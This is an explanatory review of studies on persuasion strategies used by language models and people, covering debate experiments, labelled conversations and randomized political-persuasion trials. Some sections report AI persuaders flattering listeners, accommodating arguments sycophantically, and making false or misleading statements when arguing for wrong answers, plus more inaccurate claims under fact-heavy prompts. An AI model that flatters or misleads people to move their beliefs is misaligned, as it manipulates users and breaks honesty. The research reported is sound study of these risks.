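| Emotion only (pathos) | 42% | 24% |
| Credibility only (ethos) | 31% | 30% |
| Credibility and emotion | 43% | 49% |
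| Logic, credibility and emotion | 57% | 66% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that models give too little weight to emotion and too much to credibility. The evidence for this is thin, because only about 60 replies relied on emotion alone and about a dozen on credibility alone. The nine-point difference in the last row is much more reliable, because around 900 replies combined all three appeals. Models were more receptive than people to that combination, but the data don't show which appeal was responsible.

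They also found that wording affected models and people differently, which matters for the nine categories. Replies with more uses of "we" and "our" were less likely to persuade the models, but these words made no reliable difference to people. Posters found replies more persuasive when they brought in new vocabulary, while replies that stayed close to the original post worked better on the models. A persuader that practises on a model might therefore learn to echo what the listener has just said, which an annotator could see as attentiveness and a human listener as a lack of ideas.

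A model can also respond differently to the same argument when its role changes. Chen and colleagues asked the eight models to predict, as outside observers, whether a reply would change the poster's mind. All eight judged fewer replies successful than when they played the poster. The share fell by about 24 to 26 percentage points when the reply used logic, and by 14 to 20 points when it didn't. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave the same answer in both roles only 41 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model playing the poster is under more pressure to accommodate the argument, a tendency known as sycophancy. Bob may be under the same pressure, because he has to answer Alice directly.

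Changing a listener's mind is different from improving her judgment, and people and models may differ in both. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested judgment with questions that had a right answer. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technical subject, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. A judge chose the statement that seemed correct, read the debate and chose again.

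Human judges improved from 41.3 to 57.6 percent correct. Among the models, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though that fall could be due to chance. The small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent, so it did no better than random guessing after reading the debate.

The stronger models had less to gain because they probably knew many of the answers already, but this can't explain why Gemma got so much worse. Its starting score shows that it often preferred the correct statement, yet it abandoned many of those answers after a debate in which both sides had equal space. Counting only changes of mind would have made Gemma seem very easy to persuade.

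Carro and colleagues also tested a setup closer to Han and colleagues' conversations, in which a single model argues for one statement, true or false, and the judge can question it. Human judges didn't become more accurate, going from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. In another version, the judge was Claude Sonnet 4, which the researchers had first given a true or false general belief about the subject. With a true belief, its accuracy fell from 92 to 75 percent after the conversation, and with a false one it rose from 11 to 21 percent. The persuader had pulled it towards the truth in some cases and away from it in others, and both would count as successes if measured by agreement shift.

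## Labelled conversations with people

Han and colleagues tested their persuader on other models. Researchers have also labelled conversations in which the listener was a person, or a model playing one. Some only counted strategies, while others compared the labels with what listeners did next, such as choosing a different answer, giving money to charity or saying they had changed their minds. Each team used its own list of strategies, so comparing their results requires translating the labels into the nine categories, and some labels don't fit any of them.

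### When nobody has asked to be persuaded

Most people who ask a chatbot a question want information or advice rather than a debate. Poungpeth and colleagues checked which persuasion techniques appear anyway. They took the ten most popular posts from each of four Reddit forums, on marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations of complicated subjects, and turned each post into a one-sentence question. One question was why so many people now have trouble with gluten when humans have eaten bread for thousands of years.

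A language model played the user in one of 15 styles, such as arguing, venting or telling anecdotes, and ended the conversation once it judged that the user had what they wanted. Five models answered, both with minimal instructions and with instructions to be persuasive. Combining 40 questions, 15 styles, five models and two sets of instructions gives a total of 6,000 conversations.

Gemini 2.5 Flash then labelled the replies using an existing list of 40 techniques. It found at least one technique in 7,654 of 7,657 replies from models that had no instructions to persuade. It also labelled 372 of the most popular comments by people on the original Reddit posts, and found at least one technique in 63 percent of them.

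The table shows the percentage of replies containing each of the three most common techniques. Some figures come from adding or subtracting the differences that Poungpeth and colleagues report.

| Technique | Nearest of the nine categories | Models | Models told to persuade | Reddit comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical appeal | Evidential appeals | 68.9 | 77.4 | 22.6 |
| Framing | Framing effects | 34.3 | 52.7 | 4.9 |
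| Reflective thinking (prompting the user to think something through) | None | 21.3 | 3.7 | 2.7 |

Many of these replies probably weren't trying to change anyone's mind. In one example from the labelling instructions, a chatbot's explanation of how nicotine patches work counts as a logical appeal because it goes step by step. By that standard, any decent answer to the gluten question is also a logical appeal. Logical appeals were most common, at 82 percent, in the conversations based on the forum for simple explanations, where the user had asked for one.

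The models' persuasion strategies varied widely by subject. Logical appeals appeared in 78 percent of replies about marketing and 76 percent of those about politics. In conversations about mental health, encouragement appeared in 53 percent of replies, compared with 20 percent overall, and the models also offered more affirmation, compliments and hopeful language. Most of this would count as emotional appeals, though compliments have no category of their own.

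Poungpeth and colleagues worry that so much encouragement could confirm harmful beliefs or keep people from seeking professional help. The label can't be used to tell whether this happens, because it covers a chatbot encouraging someone to see a doctor as well as one encouraging them to throw away their pills.

The models also differed from one another. Claude Sonnet 4 used logical appeals 9 percentage points more often than the average, and quoted evidence 8 points more often. Qwen3 appealed to positive emotion 11 points more often than the average, and GPT-5 used framing 8 points more often. The user's style mattered much less. Logical appeals were the most common technique whether the user argued, vented or asked for facts, although the models gave more compliments to users who told anecdotes.

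People on Reddit appealed to negative emotions about 10 points more often than the models did, and gave non-expert testimony about 8 points more often. Testimony is hard to assign to a single category. "I gave up my car when our buses went free, and I've never missed it" could be an evidential appeal because it gives an example, an emotional appeal because Han and colleagues list personal stories there, or an appeal to authority because it relies on the speaker's own experience.

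Some of the contrast between people and models may come from how the researchers set up the comparison. The Reddit users replied to whole posts, often with personal details, while the models saw a single sentence. The most popular comment under a post may also be a joke or a word of sympathy. In tests against human labels, Gemini found a correct label less often for Reddit comments than for chatbot replies, so it may have missed more of the techniques that people used.

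When the researchers told the models to persuade, logical appeals and framing became more common, and questions that invite the user to reflect almost disappeared. The instructions also described the model as an expert in simplifying complex information and asked for clarity, which could account for some of the extra explaining. The drop in reflective questions makes sense, though, because a persuader who wants a particular answer has little reason to ask an open question. Han and colleagues also instructed their models to persuade, so the mix of strategies they found may differ from the mix a chatbot uses when somebody asks it about gluten.

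Poungpeth and colleagues suggest that models persuade by the central route and people by the peripheral one, and that this may help explain why models are so persuasive. But they didn't measure anyone's beliefs, and a user who sees a long, orderly explanation might check each step or just assume it is right because it is orderly.

### Flattery and the right answer

To find out which strategies are associated with successful persuasion, researchers need to know what the listener thought before and after the conversation. Jones and colleagues asked people 30 questions with two possible answers each. One asked whether a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day and reaches full size on day 10 was half that size on day 5 or day 9 (the answer is day 9). Participants rated their confidence in each answer, then spent up to five minutes discussing each of five questions with an advisor before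 answering again.

The advisor argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned, right or wrong. The advisor was GPT-4.5 in three of the experiments and either GPT-5 or another participant in the fourth. The advisor succeeded if the listener ended up choosing the assigned answer.

The table lists some of the labels and the percentage of conversations that contained each. The figures for models cover all four experiments.

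| Label | Nearest of the nine categories | Model persuaders | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledging the listener's point before correcting it | Common ground, sometimes | 57.2 | 25.1 |
| Mathematics | Evidential appeals | 45.1 | 12.5 |
| Scientific or logical principles | Evidential appeals | 31.0 | 8.1 |
| Analogy | Rhetoric, and often evidential appeals | 12.4 | 3.9 |
| Authority | Authority appeals | 6.5 | 5.9 |
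| Flattery | None | 32.7 | 3.4 |
| False statements | None | 50.9 | 49.3 |
| Misleading statements | None | 36.6 | 24.6 |

Flattery came mainly from GPT-4.5, which used it in 40 percent of conversations, compared with 8 percent for GPT-5 on the same questions. Overall, models and people made false statements at about the same rate, but not in the same situations. In the fourth experiment, both made false statements in most conversations when they had to defend a wrong answer. When they had the right answer, GPT-5 made false statements in about 5 percent of conversations and people in 35 percent. One person argued for a correct answer by claiming that the helium in a balloon "makes it defy gravity".

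Jones and colleagues then looked for labels associated with success. They considered only conversations in which a model argued with someone who initially disagreed, and they reported the results as odds ratios.

The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If persuaders succeed in 70 of 100 conversations, their odds are 70 to 30, or about 2.33. An odds ratio is the odds with a strategy divided by the odds without it. Flattery had an odds ratio of 1.55. If persuaders who don't flatter succeed 70 percent of the time, the odds for those who do are 2.33 × 1.55, or about 3.62, which is a success rate of 78 percent (3.62 ÷ 4.62). An odds ratio of 1.55 therefore doesn't mean 55 percent more successes. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio below 1 means that persuaders who used the strategy had lower odds of success.

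| Label | Each label alone | Labels considered together | First message only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 1.55 | 1.83 | 2.49 |
| Misleading statements | 1.51 | 1.58 | No reliable link |
| Authority | 0.56 | No reliable link | No reliable link |
| Acknowledging the listener's point | 0.39 | No reliable link | No reliable link |

The first column of results already adjusts for the listener's initial confidence, the experiment, and whether the assigned answer was true. Whether the answer was true can affect both the strategy and the result. Models defending wrong answers used less mathematics and acknowledged the listener's point more often. They also found it harder to persuade people who were confident of the right answer. Without the adjustment, acknowledging a point could look harmful just because it was common in arguments for wrong answers.

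The listener can also influence what the persuader says. "I see why you'd think that, but..." makes sense only if the listener has expressed a view, and persuaders are likely to write it to someone who is resisting. Jones and colleagues' joint model (results under "labels considered together") estimates each label's link with the outcome while holding constant the other labels and whether the listener disagreed or asked probing questions. In this model, acknowledging a point and citing authority no longer had a reliable link with failure. Both may have been common in conversations that were already going badly.

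Flattery has the opposite problem. The labelling instructions give "you're spot on!" and "great logic!" as examples, which a persuader is most likely to write to someone who has just agreed. The agreement would then have caused the flattery. To reduce this problem, Jones and colleagues labelled only the persuader's first message. They also accounted for the listener's opening message: its length, whether it was a question or a statement, and whether it disagreed or probed. Flattery was the only label that still predicted success, and its odds ratio rose to 2.49.

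This is the best evidence in the study that flattery works, but it isn't proof. Suppose one listener opens with "It's day 5" and another with "Day 5, though I always get these wrong". The persuader is more likely to praise the second listener's reasoning, and she may also be easier to persuade. The measures of her opening message would miss most of this difference in confidence. Her confidence rating from before the conversation might capture some of it, but people don't always sound as sure as they say they are. To rule out this explanation, researchers would have to choose at random which listeners the persuader flatters.

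The result for misleading statements is weaker because it disappeared in the analysis of first messages and the human raters agreed least about this label.

Giving up the claim has the strongest link to the success rate. When a model abandoned its assigned answer, its success rate fell from 71 percent to 8 percent. This is unsurprising, because a persuader who says "you're right, it's day 9" is telling the listener to keep her answer. Models gave up only once in 1,467 conversations when their answer was true, but did so in 54 percent of conversations where they had to argue for day 5. The question explains how often models gave up better than the label or the persuader's skill does.

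### Guilt and charity

*Persuasion for Good* (2019) describes a collection of 1,017 conversations between pairs of paid online workers. In each, one worker tried to persuade the other to donate part of their pay to the charity Save the Children. Agreeing meant giving up money, whereas the participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments had nothing to lose by changing an answer. The persuaders received tips on different strategies, with example sentences, while the listeners knew only that they would be talking about a charity. Afterwards each person privately entered an amount to give.

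In *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?*, Petrova, Sokol and State used three language models to relabel the whole collection with a list of 41 strategies grouped into 11 families. The models gave each of the persuaders' turns a single label. The main annotator, a version of Qwen3, labelled 44 percent of the turns as greetings, thanks and other talk that kept the conversation going.

Many of the labels fit easily into the nine categories. Rational appeals are evidential appeals, credibility appeals are authority appeals, and social proof is a social appeal. Guilt, fear, empathy, stories and moral appeals would be emotional appeals under Han and colleagues' definition. Foot-in-the-door and other appeals to consistency resemble gradual concession, although the persuader wants a donation and not just agreement with a claim. No category covers offering to match a donation or simply asking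 for one. The list of 41 has no label for rhetoric or preemptive rebuttal, so those strategies would have been given other labels.

About 54 percent of the listeners donated. Knowing which families of strategy the persuader had used hardly helped to predict who they were. Petrova and colleagues measured this with a pseudo R-squared:

pseudo R² = 1 − (log-likelihood of the model ÷ log-likelihood of the baseline)

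The baseline gives every listener the same 54 percent chance of donating. The log-likelihood is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that a set of predictions gave to the actual outcomes. A pseudo R-squared of 0 means the model did no better than the baseline, and 1 would mean it predicted every outcome with certainty.

The strategy families had a pseudo R-squared of about 0.015. The baseline assigned an average probability (geometric mean) of 50.1 percent to what each listener did, and adding the strategies raised this to about 50.6 percent. Adding how positive and interested the listener sounded raised the pseudo R-squared to 0.082 and the average probability to about 53 percent.

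Strategies may matter more than this suggests. Persuaders used four or five in a typical conversation, and 72 percent of conversations contained an appeal to norms, morality or values. If nearly everyone uses a strategy, few conversations without it are left for comparison. The analysis also recorded only whether each family of strategies was present, so one clumsy appeal to values counted the same as five good ones. Mistakes in the labels would weaken the predictions further.

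When the researchers tested the 11 families one at a time, none was reliably linked to donating. But one individual strategy, guilt, stood out because listeners donated in 33 percent of the 104 conversations that contained it, compared with 56 percent of the others. In one conversation that ended without a donation, the persuader says that children are dying of hunger and asks, "Don't you want to help stop that?"

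This result would probably not have shown up under the nine categories, because guilt, empathy and personal stories all count as emotional appeals. The main annotator found guilt in 129 turns and an appeal to empathy or a personal story in 445. If guilt discouraged people while stories encouraged them, a count of emotional appeals could easily show no effect.

Guilt may also be a response to failure. Petrova and colleagues divided the 104 conversations by when the persuader first used it:

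| First use of guilt | Conversations | Listeners who donated |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 37 | 45.9% |
| Middle | 35 | 34.3% |
| Late | 32 | 15.6% |
| Never | 913 | 56.0% |

If guilt itself put people off, early guilt should also reduce donations, and might reduce them more because the listener has longer to resent it. If persuaders turn to guilt when a listener is refusing, donations should be least common when guilt comes late, as they were. The donation rate was lower with early guilt than with no guilt, but with only 37 conversations the difference could be due to chance. This suggests that much of the link between guilt and fewer donations comes from persuaders running out of other ideas, though it doesn't rule out some harm from guilt itself.

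Guilt still predicted fewer donations after the researchers adjusted for the listener's mood and interest, with an odds ratio of 0.60. The adjustment is hard to interpret because they measured mood over the whole conversation, so a listener's negative mood could be either a cause or a result of the persuader's use of guilt.

All three annotators' labels produced a gap of about 23 or 24 percentage points, but the annotators often disagreed about which conversations contained guilt. Only 16 conversations got the label from all three. The result therefore doesn't depend on one annotator's quirks, but all three labelled conversations with the same listeners, so their labels don't show whether the gap would recur with new people.

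Reciprocity had the clearest positive link with donating. Listeners donated in 72 percent of conversations that contained it and 52 percent of the rest. But in the paper's example, the persuader writes, "That's great! Every bit helps, I will match your donation myself." The listener seems to have already agreed to donate, so the offer probably came too late to persuade her.

*Persuasion for Good* assigned people to their roles at random, which makes it unlikely that generous listeners systematically met persuaders with a particular style. But it didn't assign the strategies at random, so persuaders could change their approach during the conversation as they saw how the listener responded.

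### Evidence and concession on ChangeMyView

People who post on ChangeMyView mark the replies that changed their minds, so researchers have a record of which replies were persuasive without running an experiment. Three studies used the same large collection of these discussions, and their findings about evidence appear to conflict.

In *Change My View?*, Freeborn and colleagues labelled replies with ten strategies and estimated how well each predicted a changed mind. These are eight of the results. A positive coefficient means the strategy was associated with success, and a negative one with failure.

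| Label | Nearest of the nine categories | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Conceding and compromising | Common ground, in part | +0.86 |
| Building empathy and rapport | Emotional or common ground appeals | +0.39 |
| Credibility and authority | Authority appeals | +0.07 (not reliable) |
| Emotional appeals and manipulation | Emotional appeals and rhetoric, in part | +0.02 (not reliable) |
| Reframing and redefining | Framing effects | −0.11 (not reliable) |
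| Logical reasoning and evidence | Evidential appeals | −0.16 |
| Challenging assumptions and arguments | None | −0.37 |
| Deflecting | None | −0.48 |

These coefficients come from a model that also included a language model's forecast of whether the poster would be persuaded, and that let the link between each strategy and persuasion vary with that forecast. They therefore show the direction of each link better than its size.

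Han and colleagues' nine categories include rebutting an objection before it is raised but not challenging an argument already made, which is a surprising gap in a list about debate.

The statistical support for the negative coefficient for evidence is weak. Its p-value was 0.029, so if there were no real link, one at least this strong would appear by chance about 3 percent of the time. But with ten strategies, the chance of at least one such result is about one in four, assuming the tests are independent. The label also oddly combines statistics with analogies and appeals to logic, while citing evidence and quoting sources belong under credibility and authority. A reply that linked to a study could have received either label, or both.

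Chen and colleagues compared pairs of replies to the same post, one successful and one not, so differences between original posters or topics can't explain their results. They didn't label concessions, but they did record whether a reply contained a link. Replies with links were more likely to succeed, with an odds ratio of 1.16 after adjusting for length and other features. Confident words such as "certainly" were also associated with success, though only slightly (1.07).

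Dönmez and Falenska (2025), in *I understand your perspective*, found a stronger link. They used programs that score a text on nine social purposes, such as sharing knowledge, expressing trust or pointing out a similarity, and analysed only posts on social and political subjects. Replies that had changed the poster's mind had 84 percent higher odds of conveying knowledge than other replies, and 58 percent higher odds of pointing out a similarity, a purpose that resembles common ground.

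Much of the disagreement may come from the studies' different standards for what counts as evidence. Chen and colleagues' logos label was broad enough to fit almost every reply. Dönmez and Falenska counted a text as conveying knowledge only if it scored higher than about 85 percent of the texts, before a further adjustment for length. A reply with one vague reason would probably count as logos but not as knowledge. The evidential category uses the broader standard, so counting evidential appeals could miss an advantage for replies that give a lot of information.

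The results on concession also seem to conflict, but the two studies labelled different things. Conceding was the best predictor of success in *Change My View?*, where Freeborn and colleagues' label requires the persuader to concede a point, offer a compromise or find common ground. Jones and colleagues found that persuaders who acknowledged the listener's point tended to fail, but a persuader can write "I see why you'd think that" without granting anything. Neither label corresponds to gradual concession. Jones and colleagues' result also disappeared once they allowed for the listener's resistance, and some of the concessions on ChangeMyView may have come from posters who had already been won over. The studies therefore don't show whether granting a point helps.

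Polite acknowledgment seems to be especially common in text written by models. Dönmez and Falenska had three older models, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, reply to the same posts. Nearly all their replies expressed trust, often by opening with "I understand your perspective". Among the human replies that had changed a poster's mind, trust was the second least common of the nine purposes. The models' replies were also less likely to convey knowledge or similarity, the two purposes most clearly linked to success.

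Even so, in 83 of 100 pairs of replies, most of the online workers who compared them thought GPT-3.5's reply was more likely to change the poster's mind than a human reply that had actually done so. The workers were guessing what would persuade someone else, and the original posters never saw the models' replies. The preference was also about the same whether the human reply conveyed trust or knowledge, so the experiment doesn't show that the workers preferred the model's replies for their politeness.

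Strategy labels can also be tested by using them to predict which argument will persuade. In *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies*, Labruna and colleagues gave five language models pairs of replies from ChangeMyView, in which one reply had changed the poster's mind. The models scored every reply on six broad strategies, including justification, simplification and attacks on reputation, and a small program learned to predict the persuasive reply from those scores. It was right for 61 to 65 percent of pairs, against 50 percent for guessing.

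The models did almost as well without any list of strategies. When they read the original post and rated how persuasive each reply was, the higher-rated reply was the winner in 59 to 62 percent of pairs. The program had also learned from thousands of earlier pairs, while these simple ratings involved no training. Accuracy was generally higher for discussions of food, culture, religion and ethics than for economics, politics, gender and minority rights. Labruna and colleagues suggest that people's opinions on the second group are more entrenched, so the choice of strategy makes less difference.

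## Experiments that fix the strategy in advance

In the labelled conversations, persuaders chose their strategies as they went along, so an appeal to guilt could have been a response to a refusal instead of its cause. An experimenter can rule this out by choosing the strategy at random before the listener says anything.

Suppose 2,000 residents agree to read a leaflet about free buses. A computer picks half of them at random to get a leaflet with the Eastford figure, and the rest get one about the pensioner counting her coins. Some residents already like the idea and some never change their minds, but random assignment spreads them about evenly between the two groups. If readers of the first leaflet are clearly more favorable on average, the leaflet must be the reason.

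The razor and disease experiments used this design. But random assignment shows only that one leaflet worked better than the other. The leaflet with the figure may also have been shorter or better written, so the result doesn't yet show that evidential appeals work better than emotional ones.

### Messages written by people

Researchers have run well over a thousand experiments that compare two versions of a message. Meta-analyses combine the results of many of these experiments, grouped by the question they study. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reanalyzed 30 of these meta-analyses, covering 1,149 studies and 280,591 participants. *Message Generalizations That Support Evidence-Based Persuasive Message Design* recommends this kind of evidence, from repeated randomized trials that report the size of an effect and its uncertainty,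 not just whether it is statistically significant.

Two common measures of size are d and r. To get d, researchers divide the difference between the two groups' averages by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual people vary. If readers of the Eastford leaflet rate free buses at 55 out of 100 and readers of the pensioner leaflet at 50, with a standard deviation of 25, then d is (55 − 50) ÷ 25 = 0.2. The other measure, r, is the correlation between the version people read and the rating they gave. With two groups of equal size,

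r = d ÷ √(d² + 4)

so a d of 0.2 is an r of about 0.10. An r of 0 means that the two versions worked equally well, even if both worked brilliantly.

O'Keefe and Hoeken also give a 95 percent prediction interval for each comparison, which is the range where they would expect the effect in a new, similar study to fall. It is wider than the confidence interval, which shows only where the average probably lies. For messages that tell a story, compared with messages that don't, the average r is 0.067, with a confidence interval from 0.028 to 0.105 and a prediction interval from −0.107 to 0.237. Stories have a small advantage on average, but a story in a new study could easily do worse than a message without one.

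The table shows the comparisons closest to the nine categories. A positive r favors the version named first.

| Nearest category | Comparison | Studies | Average r | Prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | More evidence or less | 31 | 0.23 | 0.04 to 0.40 |
| Evidential, emotional | Statistics or a story | 16 | 0.04 | −0.31 to 0.39 |
| Authority | Naming the source of information or not | 13 | 0.07 | −0.11 to 0.25 |
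| Emotional | Strong threat or weak threat | 48 | 0.10 | −0.40 to 0.55 |
| Emotional | Humor or none | 58 | 0.12 | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| Common ground | Fitting the message to the audience's culture or not | 67 | 0.07 | −0.22 to 0.36 |
| Framing | Benefits of acting or costs of not acting | 165 | 0.02 | −0.15 to 0.18 |
| Rhetoric | Metaphor or none | 91 | 0.07 | −0.12 to 0.25 |
| Rhetoric | Rhetorical question or statement | 18 | 0.06 | −0.10 to 0.22 |
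| Preemptive rebuttal | Both sides or one side | 107 | 0.00 | −0.28 to 0.27 |

The comparison between more and less evidence is the only one here with a prediction interval entirely above zero, so adding evidence should nearly always help at least a little. An annotator using the nine categories wouldn't record this difference in the amount of evidence.

The average for two-sided messages includes messages that mention opposing arguments without refuting them. O'Keefe and Hoeken found a negative average effect for these messages, so the table probably understates how well preemptive rebuttals work.

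O'Keefe and Hoeken's table omits several strategies. They left out reviews of source credibility because the experiments change the speaker and not the message, and foot-in-the-door because it depends on an earlier request. They excluded one review of guilt because it had fewer than ten results, and others because they weren't about the choice between two versions of a message. The table also has no row for social norms or inoculation. *Effective strategies for changing public opinion*, a literature review, reports small or moderate effects for many features of speakers and messages. It finds that a credible speaker usually helps, especially with listeners who aren't thinking carefully, and that appeals to fear or guilt can help but can also backfire.

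### Small and unreliable differences

Across all 30 comparisons the median r was 0.10, and 28 of the 30 prediction intervals included both positive and negative values. O'Keefe and Hoeken conclude that picking the version that is more persuasive on average usually helps a little and sometimes hurts. They would still tell a persuader to "play the odds" and choose that version.

O'Keefe and Hoeken looked at whether each strategy works well under the right conditions, such as humor for an audience that doesn't much care about the subject. For each comparison, they picked the condition with the largest average effect. The median of those effects was only 0.13, and it was still 0.13 when they combined two conditions. But only 15 of the 30 comparisons had enough studies to examine even one condition, so the conditions that matter may be ones that few researchers have tested.

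Some of the unreliability may come from how the experiments are designed. Most use a single message to represent each strategy, which O'Keefe and Hoeken compare to studying the difference between men and women by measuring one man and one woman. The experiments are also too small. An 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of r = 0.10 requires about 780 participants, and the median study had 161.

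People usually reply to findings like these that small effects can matter at scale, and O'Keefe and Hoeken agree. If one leaflet wins over one more reader in a hundred than another does, it gains 400 extra votes among 40,000 readers, which could decide a close referendum on free buses. But even if a small average advantage is worth having, a campaign can't rely on it, because its own leaflet might be an exception. It would have to test both leaflets on its own voters first.

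It is also unclear whether the small advantages of several strategies add up when a persuader uses them together. O'Keefe and Hoeken found no direct evidence on this. In related research on behavior-change programs, combinations have sometimes done better than a single method, sometimes worse and sometimes the same.

### Eight prompts for changing opinions

Language models make it easier to avoid the single-message problem because a model can argue for thousands of different claims while following the same instruction. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used language models to compare eight prompts in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, released in July 2025 and published in *Science* that December.

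The researchers recruited 76,977 adults in the UK and used 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a claim from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. They assigned the model's prompt at random.

| Prompt | What the model should do | Nearest of the nine categories |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Present many facts and pieces of evidence | Evidential |
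| Storytelling | Share personal experiences and build a narrative | Emotional |
| Norms | Show that others agree, especially similar or important people | Social |
| Moral reframing | Connect the claim to the listener's own moral values | Common ground or emotional |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the listener's views before arguing | None |
| Debate | Combine devices from debates in the UK parliament | Several |
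| Mega | Choose freely among all of these | Any |
| Plain | Be as persuasive as possible | Any |

The information prompt moved opinion the most, by 10.60 points compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. The plain prompt moved it by 8.34 points, and the second-best prompt beat the plain one by about 1.4 points. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the plain prompt.

With the plain prompt, the model could still cite as many facts as it liked. The gap of about 2.3 points therefore measures the benefit of asking for more facts, and doesn't show how well a model would persuade without any. Deep canvassing may have been at a disadvantage because conversations averaged seven turns, and a model that spends the first few asking questions has fewer left to make its case.

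Even the best prompt made less difference than the choice of model. Two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, differed by 3.5 points. Telling the model about the listener helped by only 0.4 points on average, which is consistent with Han and colleagues' finding that their persuader did almost as well with random information about Bob's attitudes.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which models seemed to persuade less when prompted to write emotional messages than when prompted to use logical reasoning. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, found that models persuaded voters with facts and evidence rather than psychological techniques.

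### More claims and more mistakes

Hackenburg and colleagues think the information prompt worked because it led models to make more claims. They measured this as information density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation. GPT-4o counted the claims, and on a sample of messages its counts correlated strongly with those of professional fact-checkers (0.87).

Across the prompts, each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of opinion change. At that rate, seven or eight extra claims would account for the information prompt's entire 2.26-point advantage over the plain prompt (2.26 ÷ 0.30 ≈ 7.5). The correlation between density and persuasion was 0.76, but this estimate was very uncertain (interval 0.05 to 0.99).

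Something besides the number of claims must also affect persuasion. In another part of the study, a model wrote at least 12 possible replies at every turn, and a second model chose the one it predicted would be most persuasive. With open-source models, this added 2.3 points of opinion change but only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points each, those claims would explain about a third of a point of the 2.3. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that information density accounts for 44 percent of the variation in persuasion across all their conditions.

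The models also made more mistakes when they gave more information. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated the accuracy of each claim from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted claims that scored above 50 as accurate. By this measure, 81 percent of all claims were accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the figure was 78 percent with other prompts but 62 percent with the information prompt.

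That model made fewer than 10 claims per conversation with the other prompts and more than 25 with the information prompt. If we use 10 and 25 as round figures, a listener would hear about 8 accurate and 2 inaccurate claims with the other prompts, and about 16 accurate and 9 inaccurate claims with the information prompt. The information prompt therefore roughly doubled the number of accurate claims and quadrupled the number of inaccurate ones.

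This doesn't mean that false claims persuade better than true ones, as an expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain points out. The researchers tested this by telling one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information. It was no more persuasive than with the ordinary information prompt, but its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so the test was weak. Better evidence comes from comparing all the conditions in the study. Among those with the same number of claims, the ones with more inaccurate claims weren't more persuasive.

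### The same prompt with newer models

Whether the information prompt helps seems to depend on the model. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, used the prompt again in two experiments with 19,145 participants. (This is a different Chen from the one whose team studied ChangeMyView.) The models argued about a $15 federal minimum wage or about whether illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge local residents.

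The table shows the results of the second experiment, from late 2025. The figures are percentage-point increases in the share of people on the persuader's side, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation.

| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

The information prompt had no overall advantage. The gains for Claude and Grok are small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates, and in the first experiment both models gained less than one point. The loss for GPT is more convincing because it happened twice. In the first experiment, GPT-4.1 fell from 17.1 with the plain prompt to 12.7 with the information prompt.

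Chen, Kalla and Le then had GPT-5.2 rate the conversations for ten strategies. With the information prompt, the models cited more sources and numbers, as intended, but they also appealed less to morals and values. With the plain prompt, GPT-5 was unusually likely to urge people to act, for example by calling their state representative that week. The information prompt may therefore have made the models use an effective strategy less. It's hard to be sure, because a persuader might suggest calling a representative only once the listener already agrees.

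Lin and colleagues instead forbade models to use facts. Chen, Kalla and Le warn that such a rule could make a model worse in general. A model that has to avoid facts may also write vaguer answers or dodge the listener's questions, and either could make it less persuasive.

### From opinions to petitions

A listener may agree with a claim and still do nothing about it. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask people in the UK to sign real petitions on subjects such as child poverty, facial recognition and tree protection. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address.

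In March 2026, the researchers tested eight prompts on 9,950 people. The table shows how much each prompt raised the share of people who signed, compared with people who had chatted with a model about a neutral subject.

| Prompt | What the model should do | Nearest of the nine categories | Increase in signing (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | Choose freely among all the others | Any | 23.7 |
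| Implementation intentions | Help the listener plan when, where and how to act | None | 21.2 |
| Commitment escalation | Lead the listener from shared values to a stated intention and then a pledge | Gradual concession | 20.6 |
| Four others: emotion, anticipated regret, identity, and the difference one person's action makes | Varies | Emotional, evidential or none | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Issue information | Give facts and evidence about the issue | Evidential | 16.2 |

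Issue information ranked last for getting people to sign the petition, though it was among the best prompts for raising support for it. There is no sign that the prompts that raise support most also raise signing most. The correlation between the two effects was 0.18 across the eight prompts, which is a very imprecise estimate from so few prompts, and 0.05 in an earlier experiment with 15 combinations of model and prompt.

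A likely explanation is that the prompts affected different people. Opinions changed mostly among participants who hadn't supported the petition, while signing rose mostly among those who already supported it. Someone who already wants free buses doesn't need to hear about Eastford again, but may need to know that the petition closes on Friday and takes a minute to sign.

Commitment escalation is the strategy in these experiments most similar to gradual concession. It did well, but all eight prompts worked, and the best and worst were only 7.5 points apart. The result is also about getting people to act, not about getting them to accept a more controversial claim.

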